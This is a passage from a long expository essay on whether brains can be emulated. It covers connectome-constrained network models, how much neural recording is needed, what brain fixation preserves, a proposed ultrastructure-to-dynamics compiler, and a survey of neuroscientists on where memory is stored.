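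But an upload, even a partial one, should be a copy of a particular animal. Eon's fly combines one fly's brain wiring with a visual system merged from several reconstructions and a body scanned from another animal. All its brain neurons have the same electrical properties, and Andregg himself says it can't form long-term memories. If it counts as a partial upload, then so did Philip Shiu's model in 2024, before it had a body. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it an "embodied model".

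A stricter test is whether a copy keeps something that only the original animal had, such as a memory. Researchers could train some flies to avoid one smell and others to avoid a different one, scan them all, and build every copy by the same procedure without being told which fly had learned what. Each copy should then avoid the smell its original had learned to avoid. Minnick and colleagues got their simulated fly to turn away from an odour by weakening some of its synapses as it foraged. A model of this kind can therefore hold such a memory, but that fly learned it in the simulation, not before being scanned. If copies of differently trained flies all behaved the same way, the scan or the model would have lost the memory, even if the copies walked well.

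## How much recorded activity would settle what the wiring leaves open?

Without recordings from real Kenyon cells, nobody could have known that far too many were active in the simulated fly of Minnick and colleagues. But recording is slow, invasive and never complete, so anyone building an emulation needs to know how few neurons they need to record and how much the wiring can fill in. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar have developed a theory for working this out in simulated networks.

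### A student with the right wiring

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, compare two simulated networks. The "teacher" stands in for a real brain. The "student" has the same wiring but is built without information about the properties of the teacher's neurons. An algorithm adjusts the student's neurons until their activity matches the teacher's in a small "recorded" sample of neurons. The researchers can then check whether the other neurons match too, because they built the teacher and know the activity of every neuron in it.

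A simple network of this kind follows two equations:

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ rⱼ + uᵢ

rⱼ = φ(gⱼxⱼ + bⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the input current that has built up in neuron i, rⱼ is the firing rate of neuron j, and u is input from outside the network. The function φ converts current into firing rate. Each neuron has a gain g, which sets how steeply its firing rate rises with current, and a bias b, which sets how close it is to firing before any input arrives. The student and teacher share W, but the student has to learn g and b.

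Knowing the wiring leaves far fewer unknowns to find. A network of 300 neurons has 600 unknown gains and biases. If the wiring is unknown too, there are also up to 90,000 unknown connection strengths.

The wiring and the task together often leave a network's activity undetermined, as Beiran explains in a talk on the theory, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. So modellers can't count on finding the 600 numbers without recordings, just by training the student to do the teacher's task. Lappalainen and colleagues did something similar when they trained their fly models to detect motion. A task tests only the network's output, which usually combines many neurons into a few numbers, and different activity inside the network can give the same output. That is how some of the fly models could have T4c backwards and still detect motion almost as well as the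 others.

### Why a few neurons can reveal the rest

Recording a sample of neurons helps because neurons in a network rarely vary independently. The dimensionality of their activity is roughly the number of quantities needed to describe what they are all doing at a given moment. For the fly's compass it is about two, because the position and height of the bump of activity describe most of what the ring is doing.

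In one special case, the algebra shows exactly how this works. Suppose that the wiring has a simple structure, made from D patterns:

Wᵢⱼ = mᵢ₁n₁ⱼ + mᵢ₂n₂ⱼ + … + mᵢ_D n_Dⱼ

If there is no outside input, then once the effects of the starting values have faded, every neuron's current is a mixture of the same D signals:

xᵢ = mᵢ₁z₁ + mᵢ₂z₂ + … + mᵢ_D z_D

Each signal follows its own equation, dzₖ/dt = −zₖ + Σⱼ nₖⱼrⱼ. The connectome supplies every m. Measuring the current in D suitable neurons therefore gives researchers D equations for the D unknown signals. They can solve for the signals and then calculate the current in every other neuron, however many there are.

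Suppose D is 2, neuron A's current is z₁, neuron B's is 3z₁ − z₂, and the task requires only that z₁ + z₂ = 0.6. The signals z₁ and z₂ could be 0.4 and 0.2, which gives B a current of 1.0, or 0.2 and 0.4, which gives it 0.2. The network performs the task equally well either way. If a recording shows that A's current is 0.4, then z₂ is 0.2 and B's current is 1.0. The choice of neurons matters, because recording a third neuron whose current is 2z₁ would add no information to a recording of A.

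Real wiring is less tidy, and instruments usually detect firing or calcium instead of current, so the student has to search for gains and biases that fit. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that a student given recordings of a small number of neurons could infer the activity of the others well above chance. The number needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not the size of the network. A student without the connectome failed. The algebra suggests why. If B's connections are unknown, so is the formula 3z₁ − z₂, and it can't be derived from any recording of A.

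They tried the method on two circuits built from fly connectomes: a larva's motor and premotor neurons, which control its muscles, and the adult's compass. In both cases the teacher was another simulation, not a living fly. An emulation would also have to do better than "well above chance."

A student can also reproduce the activity with the wrong gains and biases. In the special case, these affect the signals only through the sums Σⱼ nₖⱼrⱼ, so one neuron's low gain can make up for another's high one. This is the same degeneracy as in the crab's ganglion, and two students that produce the same activity today could differ once a drug or a fever changes their neurons.

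The theory can also rank neurons by how much recording each one would improve the predictions. Liu found something similar after varying seven unmeasured parameters in the mushroom-body model. One of them, the share of active cells belonging to the α′β′ subtype, accounted for almost 90 per cent of the variation in how far the real wiring beat scrambled wiring. Setting that share from imaging data, taken from flies other than the one in the connectome, was enough to make the real wiring do worse than scrambled wiring. This is encouraging for the weak form of the calibration claim, since a modeller may need only a few well-chosen measurements.

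### Why a human brain may be harder

The student knows the teacher's wiring perfectly, but nobody will know a human brain's wiring that well. Yad and Nabila compared two maps of the same fly's compass, made with different synapse-detection programs. The difference between them was about 80 per cent as large as the difference between the maps of the two most similar flies.

The student also has only two unknowns per neuron, or about 172 billion for a human brain, because the strength of every connection is assumed to be known. A synapse count gives the strength only if all synapses of one kind are equally strong, but the synapses that Bartol and colleagues measured varied 60-fold in size. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses had its own unknown strength, the problem would be much closer to the one the student failed, where the wiring was unknown. Measuring the size of each synapse under the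 microscope should remove much, though probably not all, of this uncertainty.

A further assumption is that both networks obey the same equation. A real brain also has gap junctions, neuropeptides and branching neurons whose parts behave differently. A student network that lacks these features might still match the recorded neurons by distorting its gains, but then make wrong predictions elsewhere.

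But the most uncertain assumption is low dimensionality. Laboratory animals often repeat one simple task, which limits the variety of their activity. The dimensionality of everything a person can think, remember and do could be far higher. A recording can also reveal only the parameters that affect brain activity during the recording. If the toy population stays silent throughout, the recording can't show whether a push would have switched it on.

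*ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) found a small example of this in a simulation of fly walking. It searched for the smallest set of neurons that could perform each of two tasks. The two sets had 155 and 149 neurons, but most were inputs and outputs that the search had to keep. Of the 11 other neurons that appeared in either set, only three appeared in both. A researcher who chose which neurons to record by studying one task could miss neurons that matter for the other.

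Less recording would be needed if all neurons of one type shared the same properties. Recording some of them during one activity would then help predict what the others do during another, so a person would not have to recall every memory while being recorded. If learning has changed the gains of individual cells, this approach fails for those cells.

### Recordings without a wiring diagram

Some researchers instead start with plenty of recorded activity and little or no wiring. *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* (Wakhloo and Mizera, 2026) shows that activity can in principle reveal the wiring in a wide range of model networks. Wakhloo and Mizera split the correlation between two neurons into contributions from direct connections, two-step routes and longer routes, much like the series for the worm's signals. They can then estimate the direct connection from correlations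 between very fast fluctuations.

A simple calculation suggests why fast signals help identify direct connections. Synapses smooth out these signals, so if each synapse passes on 10 per cent of a fast fluctuation, a two-synapse route passes on only 1 per cent. The theory assumes that the network's overall activity is steady and that its neurons don't fire in step, which isn't true of a brain in deep sleep or a seizure. It also needs faster recordings than most large-scale imaging provides.

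A model can fit recordings very well without finding the right connections. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues simulated two circuits, each with an area A and an area B of 250 spiking neurons. Signals ran back from B to A in only one of the circuits. The researchers tuned the circuits so that each neuron had almost the same average activity in both, then trained artificial networks on 1,000 recorded trials from each circuit.

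Some of these networks were generic, meaning that any neuron could excite or inhibit any other. In the rest, which followed a few facts of anatomy, each neuron was either excitatory or inhibitory, and inhibitory neurons could connect only to neurons in their own area.

On new, undisturbed trials, the generic networks did slightly better than the networks with anatomical rules. The researchers then simulated optogenetics, a technique that uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off. Silencing area B changed how often area A responded by about 3 percentage points in one original circuit and not at all in the other. In the generic networks, silencing B made A respond on every trial. Across all the tests, which included activating B as well as silencing it, the generic networks misjudged the change in A's response rate by an average of 48.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for the networks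 with anatomical rules.

The advantage was smaller in real animals. Sourmpis and colleagues used recordings from 18 mice that had learned to lick for water after something touched a whisker. They fitted 1,500 model neurons across six areas of cortex to these recordings, then predicted how silencing each area would change the licking. The average error was 21 percentage points for the generic model and 16 for the model with anatomical rules. The model with anatomical rules still underestimated the effect of silencing three of the areas. As before, the generic model fitted the recordings made without silencing better.

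Most of the improvement came from the two rules about excitation and inhibition, and much less came from giving the neurons realistic spikes. Although the rules are far cruder than a connectome, they improved the predictions more than a closer fit to the recordings did. A close match between an emulation and someone's recorded activity is therefore weak evidence that the emulation works the way that person's brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise warn that passive recordings often fail to determine a model's parameters, and they recommend stimulating neurons while recording. This is routine in mice, but doctors can rarely do it in people.

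### When a good reconstruction makes bad forecasts

*Network reconstruction may not mean dynamics prediction* (Yu and Huang, 2025) reverses Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's arrangement. The student is given how each neuron behaves but has to learn the strength of every connection from recordings of all the neurons. Yu and Huang used 200 neurons and changed the teacher's behaviour by making its connections stronger or weaker. When the teacher's activity died away or settled into a regular rhythm, the student learned the connections and accurately predicted the teacher's future activity.

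With stronger connections, the teacher became chaotic, which means that tiny differences in its activity grew exponentially. The student still learned the connections almost perfectly, but its predictions were good only for a while. The useful period is roughly:

T = (1/λ) ln(δ/d)

Here d is the small initial error caused by imperfect connections, δ is the largest acceptable error, and λ is the rate at which errors grow. Making the initial error ten times smaller extends the useful period by only 2.3/λ, so the returns from better measurements diminish quickly.

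This is a smaller problem for emulation than it sounds, because a living brain would presumably diverge from an exact copy of itself just as quickly as Nolte and colleagues' simulated cortex did. Yu and Huang add that the general character of the activity is still fairly predictable, even when its exact path isn't.

### The bet on foundation models

Several teams hope to overcome these problems by training foundation models on much more data. A foundation model is a large artificial network that learns general patterns from a huge dataset, as a language model does from text. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building such models of human or mouse brains in 2026, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*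 (2026) reports that Stanford wants to make a "digital twin" of the human brain from data its scientists will collect over five years. It also notes doubts about whether the plan is useful or feasible.

Weiler's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex that Andreas Tolias and colleagues trained on activity recorded while mice watched action films. The twin can predict how neurons will respond to images that were not in its training data.

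The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* offers an explanation for results like this. Large groups of neurons produce collective patterns that researchers can find in almost any sample of the group. These patterns are similar across individuals and related tasks, so a model can combine data from many brains. This is possible because the activity is low-dimensional, which is also why Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's student network needs few recordings.

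Critics worry that such models predict without explaining anything. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* contrasts them with Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the spike, which predicted its shape and explained how sodium and potassium currents produce it. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) also examines whether prediction can lead to understanding. In November 2026 Bing Wen Brunton, who helped put the worm's connectome into a fly's body, debated the question with Patrick Mineault in *The Journal of Neuroscience*. They also discussed whether understanding the brain requires a model of the body.

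An emulation could work even if nobody understood it, so this debate matters less for emulation than for neuroscience. The bigger obstacle is that a foundation model learns whatever best predicts activity, and the generic networks of Sourmpis and colleagues did the same but learned the wrong causal mechanisms. More data might fix this, especially if it includes many perturbations, and Sourmpis and colleagues don't rule that out.

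Learning from many brains also works best for what those brains have in common. A model trained on thousands of people might predict very well how someone's visual cortex will respond to a face. But it couldn't predict whose face reminds that person of a childhood friend unless the memory affected the recorded activity. The language model trained on a diary has the same limitation.

### One mouse, recorded and then mapped

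The MICrONS project recorded activity in a mouse's visual cortex, then mapped about a cubic millimetre of the same tissue with electron microscopes. The map contains around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, though people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The data include both wiring and recorded activity for nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons, according to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*.

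In 2025 the project's researchers reported that neurons with similar visual preferences were more likely to have synapses with each other. The pattern remained after they accounted for how close the neurons' branches ran, and it held both within and between layers and areas of the visual cortex.

The wiring of mammalian cortex therefore carries information about what its neurons do. But this is a tendency across thousands of pairs of neurons, and we can infer little from a single synapse about what either of its neurons responds to. It also doesn't show whether the synapses or the similar responses came first. Neurons may respond alike because they excite each other, or their synapses may have survived because the neurons were already firing together.

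*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks* also describes artificial networks that do better at decision-making tasks when their starting connections and layout imitate the MICrONS tissue. This is evidence about which designs are useful for artificial networks, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict this mouse's activity from its wiring.

A better use of the data would be to repeat the student-teacher experiment with a real circuit as the teacher, by hiding some of the recorded neurons and trying to predict their activity from the wiring and the other neurons' activity. This would be hard. The map covers about 0.2 per cent of the mouse's brain, so many of the axons entering it come from neurons outside, whose activity is part of the input u and mostly went unrecorded. With data from one mouse, we also can't tell whether another animal's recordings would have worked as well.

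Recordings have wider coverage in flies. According to Mahdavi and colleagues, Li and colleagues fitted a connectome-based model to recordings from across the fly's brain and used it to identify the neurons and synapses that keep spontaneous activity going. This begins to address the lack of spontaneous activity in Shiu's model.

### What instruments can record

No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The table gives the best coverage that Zanichelli and colleagues found as of September 2025.

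| Animal | Neurons | Recorded at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 302 | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | About 80 per cent of the brain |
| Fruit fly | About 130,000 in the brain | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | Tens of millions | About a million, all in the cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Small patches, in patients having medical treatment |

These figures come mainly from calcium imaging, which usually takes one to 30 images a second and misses many individual spikes. Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond but record only a few hundred to a few thousand neurons. Voltage imaging, which uses proteins whose brightness changes with a neuron's voltage, has begun to record tens of thousands of neurons in zebrafish larvae almost fast enough to follow spikes, though only for short periods. Most recordings last minutes or hours, and the animal's head usually has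 to stay still. Scientists have sensors for only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulators, so even the most complete recordings leave out most of the brain's chemical signals.

In people, functional MRI and EEG can cover the entire brain, but neither can pick out single neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect the gap between mapping and recording to last, because dead tissue can be imaged for as long as necessary, while a living brain has to be kept alive and working during the recording. They think mapping a whole mammalian brain is difficult but possible, and see no prospect of recording every neuron in one for the foreseeable future.

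The strong form of the calibration claim rules out human emulation for now if it requires recording every neuron in the original brain. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory suggests that a well-chosen sample of those neurons would be enough. Current microscopes may already record a large enough sample in flies and zebrafish. In people, however, doctors place electrodes where treatment requires them, and those sites are unlikely to provide the sample the theory calls for. The recordings would also have to include activity varied enough to reveal the parameters that matter.

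The weak form is much easier to satisfy, because researchers can combine recordings from many animals over many years and add perturbations that no patient would agree to. The student-teacher experiments don't test this form, because each student learned from the same network it was meant to copy. The worm and fly models are better evidence for it, but mostly for abilities that every healthy animal has. Recordings from other people can't supply what a particular person has learned. They could only provide a rule for predicting how each part of a brain behaves from what a microscope shows, such as the size of a synapse or the channels in a membrane. Nobody yet has such a rule for a whole brain, even a worm's.

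## Could a more detailed scan of a dead brain replace recordings?

A rule like that can exist only if a brain's parameters leave physical traces that outlast its activity. Many parameters depend on channels and receptors, as they do in the crab's ganglion, and a well-preserved dead brain should still contain these molecules. Advocates of brain preservation conclude that copying a brain doesn't require recording from it, as long as recordings from other brains show how to interpret the scan.

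### Two meanings of "connectome"

Michael Hendricks, a neurobiologist who studies *C. elegans*, attacked this kind of reasoning in MIT Technology Review in 2015. His article, which Fight Aging!'s *Neuroscientists Are Also Capable of Incoherent Arguments Against Cryonics* quotes at length, criticised companies that freeze the dead in the hope that someone will later revive or upload them. He pointed out that biologists had known the worm's wiring for 30 years and still couldn't simulate the worm, because "brain activity cannot be inferred from synaptic neuroanatomy". A synapse contains thousands of proteins, and its behaviour depends on which ones. Hendricks thought that memories consist of details like these, including chemical changes to molecules and where the molecules sit inside a cell. He wrote that preserving them might be possible in theory, but that nobody had the technology. He also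 argued, Business Insider reports, that the same connections can work very differently depending on the chemical signals present, as happens in the crab's ganglion.

Kenneth Hayworth, a co-founder of the Brain Preservation Foundation, answered in *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article*. He argued that the worm is hard to simulate because biologists know too little about how its types of neuron and synapse work in general, and that decades of "side" experiments on other animals could supply that knowledge. Biologists know much more about the mammalian retina, and there he expected a detailed map to show whether a given output cell responds more to a bright or a dark spot at the centre of its view. The fly models later gave his view some support, because wiring and signs were nearly enough to predict which cells respond to light and which to dark.

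Hayworth then asked whether, even with all that general knowledge, it would be impossible to tell from one worm's map that it had learned to avoid a smell. Hendricks called this an open question and cited work by Ohno and colleagues on worms that learn to avoid a taste. That learning depends on one form of the insulin receptor moving to a particular set of synapses. Hendricks didn't recall any evidence that the synapses changed shape, though as far as he knew nobody had checked with an electron microscope.

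The founder of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, commented under Hayworth's reply that Hayworth and Hendricks were using "connectome" in different senses. Hendricks meant a graph of which neurons connect to which, while Hayworth meant everything an expert could infer from detailed electron micrographs, including each neuron's type and therefore its transmitter. Hayworth was defending this fuller description, and Hendricks agreed that simulating the worm was possible in principle. They still disagreed about how heavily memory depends on changes like the receptor's move. For emulation, the question is whether those changes survive preservation and whether a microscope can detect them.

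### What fixation keeps and what it loses

Fixation stops tissue from decaying by bonding its molecules together. In *Does preservation make sense before we know how to revive*, Aurelia Song of Nectome explains that her team pumps glutaraldehyde, a small and very reactive molecule, through the blood vessels. It enters cells within seconds and starts to link proteins together. After about a minute, the inside of each cell is a gel that holds proteins, DNA and fats almost exactly where they were. In aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, technicians then vitrify the fixed brain for storage. The method won Brain Preservation Foundation prizes for a rabbit brain in 2016, as described in *Can Our Minds Live Forever?* (Shermer, 2016), and for a large mammal's brain in 2018. Unlike the mouse brain slices that German and colleagues rewarmed, fixed tissue can't resume its activity.

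Song cites several checks on what fixed tissue retains. One team used antibodies, which bind to specific proteins, to look for 62 kinds of protein that help synapses release transmitter, and found all 62 after fixation. Another found no measurable difference in total protein between fixed and frozen rat brains, even though the fixed tissue had also been treated with alcohol and a harsh solvent. A third photographed part of a neuron in a living mouse, fixed the brain, and found the same synapses on the same branch under an electron microscope. These results make it unlikely that good fixation scrambles the wiring or washes out much of the protein.

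Fixation destroys the state x. Firing stops, and the differences in ion concentration that produce a neuron's voltage disappear. Some of the molecular detail behind the parameters may be lost too. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* that today's antibodies may not detect the small chemical tags that switch proteins on and off, or the exact combination of parts in a channel, and that death may erase some of these details. If a brain goes hours without blood before fixation, cells may also die and synapses may disappear.

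Song argues that losing one kind of molecule might not matter. AMPA receptors carry most of the fast excitatory current at synapses, and about half of them wear out every 30 hours. After a week, only about 2 per cent of the original receptors remain (0.5^5.6 ≈ 0.02), yet a synapse can keep its strength for years. Other proteins must therefore maintain the right number of receptors. If fixation failed to preserve the receptors or the microscope failed to detect them, researchers could estimate their number from one of those proteins, PSD-95, or from the size of the synapse.

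This argument works well for memories that have lasted for years, since anything that survives so much replacement needs a system that keeps restoring it. It is less reassuring for memories formed in the last hour before death, which may still depend on a few active enzymes that have no backup. Song accepts that an irreplaceable protein could exist. She also accepts that her belief in structure is very convenient for her, because she sells preservation.

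The MIT Media Lab was more cautious when it announced that MIT would end a research subcontract with Nectome. According to its statement, nobody knows which kinds of molecule hold memories, so nobody can say whether a given method preserves enough of them. Song could reply that a method that preserves nearly everything doesn't depend on that knowledge. But whoever scans the brain does need to know which molecules to look for, because no microscope can identify every molecule at once.

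### What the microscopes can read

Electron microscopes show shape well but identify very few molecules. Expansion microscopy, which Edward Boyden's laboratory at MIT invented in 2015, produces somewhat less sharp images but can identify more molecules. Researchers embed the tissue in an absorbent polymer, break up the proteins that hold it together, and let it swell. The McGovern Institute's *A new method makes high-resolution imaging more accessible* describes twentyfold expansion, which moves two molecules from 20 nanometres apart to 400. An ordinary light microscope can then distinguish them, and fluorescent antibodies show which proteins they are.

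Each antibody marks only one kind of protein, and a synapse contains between 1,000 and 2,000 kinds. Researchers can use several labels in one sample, but they have to choose which proteins to label. If Hendricks is right about the worm's taste memory, a scan that left out the insulin receptor could miss that memory.

The price of imaging is falling quickly. Kording and colleagues roughly estimate that a dollar paid for imaging about a billion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of expanded tissue in 2015 and about 100 billion in 2024. A human brain has around 1,150 millilitres of grey and white matter, or about 10²¹ voxels 10 nanometres wide, so imaging it once would cost roughly $10 billion at the 2024 price. A mouse brain of half a millilitre would cost about $5 million. Neither figure includes tracing the neurons or imaging the tissue again for more labels. Electrical recording has improved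 much more slowly, with the amount of data doubling only about every seven years.

### From size to strength, and from genes to firing

A more detailed scan helps only if what it shows predicts what the cells do. In 2021, Holler and colleagues tested this for synapses by recording from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then finding the synapses between the same cells under an electron microscope. Larger synapses had stronger effects, and the relationship was roughly linear. Kording and colleagues conclude from this work that size and cell type together predict "a substantial fraction" of the variation in strength for some classes of synapse.

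They don't put a number on that fraction or extend the claim to every class. Synapses that look alike can behave differently, and an electron micrograph may not distinguish an active synapse from a silent one. A synapse's effect on the receiving neuron also depends on its location, because the signal travels along a branch whose channels may strengthen or weaken it.

An emulation may not need the exact size of every synapse. Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues studied synapses between neurons of one type in mouse visual cortex and found that their sizes are best described as either small or large, with graded variation added to both. When one neuron made two synapses on another, they tended to be both small or both large, but the graded parts of their sizes were only weakly related. If learning sets only the choice between small and large, each of these synapses stores closer to one bit than to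 the 4.7 bits that Bartol and colleagues estimated for synapses in the hippocampus, and a scanner could measure their sizes less precisely.

Excitability is harder to see because it depends on channels spread over the whole cell. The best clue so far is gene expression, which is which genes a cell uses and how heavily. In Patch-seq, a researcher records from a neuron through a fine glass tube, draws out some of its contents through the same tube, and measures the RNA, the working copies of its genes. According to Kording and colleagues, such studies show that gene expression predicts a neuron's electrical type, even among closely related inhibitory neurons.

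Predicting a neuron's type is a good start, but neurons of the same type can differ a lot, as the crab's LP cells do. Schulz, Goaillard and Marder measured three potassium currents in LP neurons and counted the RNA for the matching channels. For two of the channels, the cells with more RNA had clearly larger currents. This is some of the most encouraging evidence for a more detailed scan, since it shows that at least part of the variation within a type leaves a chemical trace in the individual cell. The trace is incomplete, because RNA doesn't show how many finished channels have reached the membrane or whether they are working.

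### Learning the translation from sample tissue

Boyden has held for years that a brain model needs more than wiring. *New Tools for Understanding and Engineering the Brain* (Boyden, 2020) lists maps of the wires, maps of the molecules along them, observations of activity, and tests that perturb the system. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Davy Deng, a student in Boyden's laboratory, also argues that a wiring diagram alone contains too little information, and takes the failure to emulate the worm as proof. Hayworth's answer to Hendricks would apply here too, since the failure could also come from ignorance about worm neurons in general. But Deng's remedy, adding chemical maps and recordings from worms, would reduce that ignorance.

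In March 2026 Boyden, Deng and 23 others, including Philip Shiu and Patrick Mineault, set out a plan for turning molecular images into parameters. They call the tool an "ultrastructure-to-dynamics compiler", by analogy with the software that translates a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run. In the terms of the four-part model, it would estimate:

P(p | s, c)

This is the probability of each possible set of parameters p, given a scan s and background facts c, such as the species and how the tissue was prepared. The scan would include wiring, cell shape and molecules. The parameters would include the strength and speed of each synapse, the conductances in each part of a neuron, how the synapses change with use, and how noisy they are.

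Kording and colleagues want a range of values for each parameter because a scan can't determine most of them exactly. For example, suppose the toy population has a w of 1, and the threshold estimated from the scan is 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The population can sustain activity only if its threshold is no higher than 1. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the threshold is that low is 84 per cent. A builder who used 0.9 every time would therefore give about 16 in 100 such populations an active state that the originals lacked. Halving the standard deviation would reduce this to about two in 100. If the estimate were 0.5, even a standard deviation of 0.1 would almost never cause this mistake.

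To learn the translation, researchers would disturb a piece of living tissue in controlled ways, for example with light that changes a neuron's voltage or a drug that blocks one channel. They would measure the response at individual synapses and branches, then fix the same piece and map its molecules. They would use machine learning to look for the relationship between the map and the measurements. Kording and colleagues think this would require paired data from hundreds of classes of synapse and cell, in different states and under several kinds of disturbance. Some tissue would be soaked in various neuromodulators so that the compiler could predict how each parameter shifts with the chemical conditions, although a scan wouldn't show what those conditions were at the moment of death.

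The compiler would need recordings only during training. "We do not need dynamics for every circuit we wish to model," Kording and colleagues write. Afterwards, anyone could apply it to a brain that nobody had recorded. If it worked, it would be the rule that the weak form of the calibration claim requires, and the strong form would be false. Boyden and Körding have also suggested calculating what some molecules do from their structure, which could further reduce the need for recordings.

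No such compiler exists, and according to Kording and colleagues, neither do the paired data needed to train one. The fly connectome has no molecular labels. The MICrONS data join wiring to activity in one mouse but lack most of the molecules and the currents at individual synapses. Lappalainen and colleagues made up for missing data by training their fly model on a task, but the parameters they found might not suit another task. Kording and colleagues compare the problem to protein folding. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, depended on a large shared collection of known shapes and on agreed tests, and neuroscience has no equivalent for synapses.

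### How the compiler could fail

The plan includes tests at three levels, with the criteria published before anyone sees the results.

| Level | The compiler must predict | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | The size and timing of the voltage change that a spike causes, including random failures | Drugs absent from the training data |
| Cell | How firing increases with input, and how the cell adapts | New cell types and new drugs that alter channels |
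| Circuit | How the activity of many neurons changes | New stimuli, or light that switches neurons on or off |

These are all perturbation tests, so a model that had only learned to imitate normal activity should fail them. The predicted ranges also have to be well calibrated. If the compiler gives a 90 per cent range for each of 1,000 synapses, about 900 of the measured strengths should fall within their ranges.

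Kording and colleagues propose the retina as the first trial, which Hayworth had also used in his argument against Hendricks. Researchers can control the light that enters the retina and record the spikes that leave it, and biologists already know its cell types well. They write that if the approach doesn't work there, the programme fails. The worm would be another good test, because its wiring is already known and any improvement in the predictions would have to come from the molecular data.

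Success in the retina wouldn't guarantee success in human cortex, where neurons vary more and learning has altered them more. A compiler trained on mice might not work on people. Researchers can record from living human cortex that surgeons sometimes remove when treating epilepsy or tumours, but these samples come from only a few parts of the brain.

Nobody knows how small errors in billions of parameters would add up, either. Kording and colleagues note that artificial networks usually still work when their weights are rounded, but the compass networks of Yad and Nabila lost their heading when their weights changed by 1 per cent. The proposal suggests recalibrating the finished model against large-scale measurements such as average activity. If those measurements had to come from the original brain, a mild version of the strong form would hold. For someone who died without being recorded,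 the measurements would have to be averages from other people, which would correct a general excess of firing better than errors specific to that person.

### What neuroscientists think the odds are

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of neuroscientists, with 312 responses from experts on memory traces and from people who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. In the most quoted result, 70.5 per cent of respondents agreed with the statement that the brain keeps long-term memories mainly in lasting changes to its connections and to the strengths of groups of synapses, rather than in finer details such as individual molecules.

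That result is weaker evidence about recordings than it seems, because the statement compares connections with molecules and doesn't mention activity. Only 45.6 per cent agreed that someone could in theory read at least one specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain, including its molecules, and 32.1 per cent disagreed. Most also thought that reading a memory would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual molecules. This needn't contradict the 70.5 per cent, since someone might need the molecular data to work out how strong the synapses are.

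The respondents also gave probabilities, on the assumption that the preservation had gone perfectly.

| Question | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Would a brain preserved by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation keep enough information to decode some long-term memories? | 41% |
| Could an emulation reproduce the original's long-term memory behaviour, using a structural map and recordings from other members of the species? | 40% |
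| Could it do so with recordings from the original brain as well as its map? | 62% |

Answers clustered around 10 per cent and around 75 per cent, so relatively few neuroscientists gave answers near the median of 41 per cent. The second question is almost exactly the weak form of the calibration claim, and the rise to 62 per cent suggests that many respondents see value in recording the individual. But for the third question, respondents were also told to assume that the map captured every scale that matters, which they were not told for the second, so some of the 22-point rise may come from the better map.

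Andrew McKenzie, one of the survey's authors, thinks the sceptics' main complaint is that structure isn't enough without dynamic measurements from each brain. He bases this on correlations between answers. People who doubted that a preserved brain would keep readable memories also tended to doubt that a brain could be emulated without prior recordings (a correlation of 0.52) and that memories could be read from any static snapshot (0.47). McKenzie thinks the complaint is very probably wrong, because long-term memories survive when the brain's activity stops.

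His reading fits the answers to another question, about what a static snapshot might lack. The most common choice, picked by 46.5 per cent of respondents, was measurements of changing activity. But 43 per cent chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states, which concerns how to interpret a memory rather than where the brain keeps it. Even with recordings and an adequate map, the median respondent saw a 38 per cent chance of failure.

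The sample is also a weak guide to the profession's views. Only 12.1 per cent of the memory experts and 7.3 per cent of the conference group responded, and about a quarter of the respondents didn't finish. The invitation did not mention brain preservation, which should have limited how many enthusiasts it attracted. The 33 memory experts gave a median of 30 per cent for decoding, against 50 per cent for the others, but the group is so small that the difference could be chance. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclose that a cryonics research fund paid for the study and that two of the three work for organizations that preserve brains or bodies.

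Song thinks the field is more united than this, and quotes 20 textbooks and papers that place memory in synapses. In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) agree that the great majority of studies support a role for synapses, but find the case still inconclusive. Part of the disagreement may be over the word "storage". According to The Transmitter's *What makes memories last*, molecular neuroscientists use it for physical things such as strengthened synapses, while systems neuroscientists tend to use it for information in the computations of a circuit.

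### A prize for reading one memory

An experiment could provide stronger evidence than a poll. Aspirational Neuroscience, a group that Hayworth runs, offers $100,000 to anyone who can decode a "non-trivial" memory, such as a mouse's learned fear of a sound, from a static map of synaptic connections. The prize resembles Seung's proposal to find a remembered sequence in a connectome, but it requires a successful demonstration. In the prize's founding document, the Brain Preservation Foundation (2019) described the existing evidence that memories are stored in the wiring as compelling but "nowhere near sufficient" as proof.

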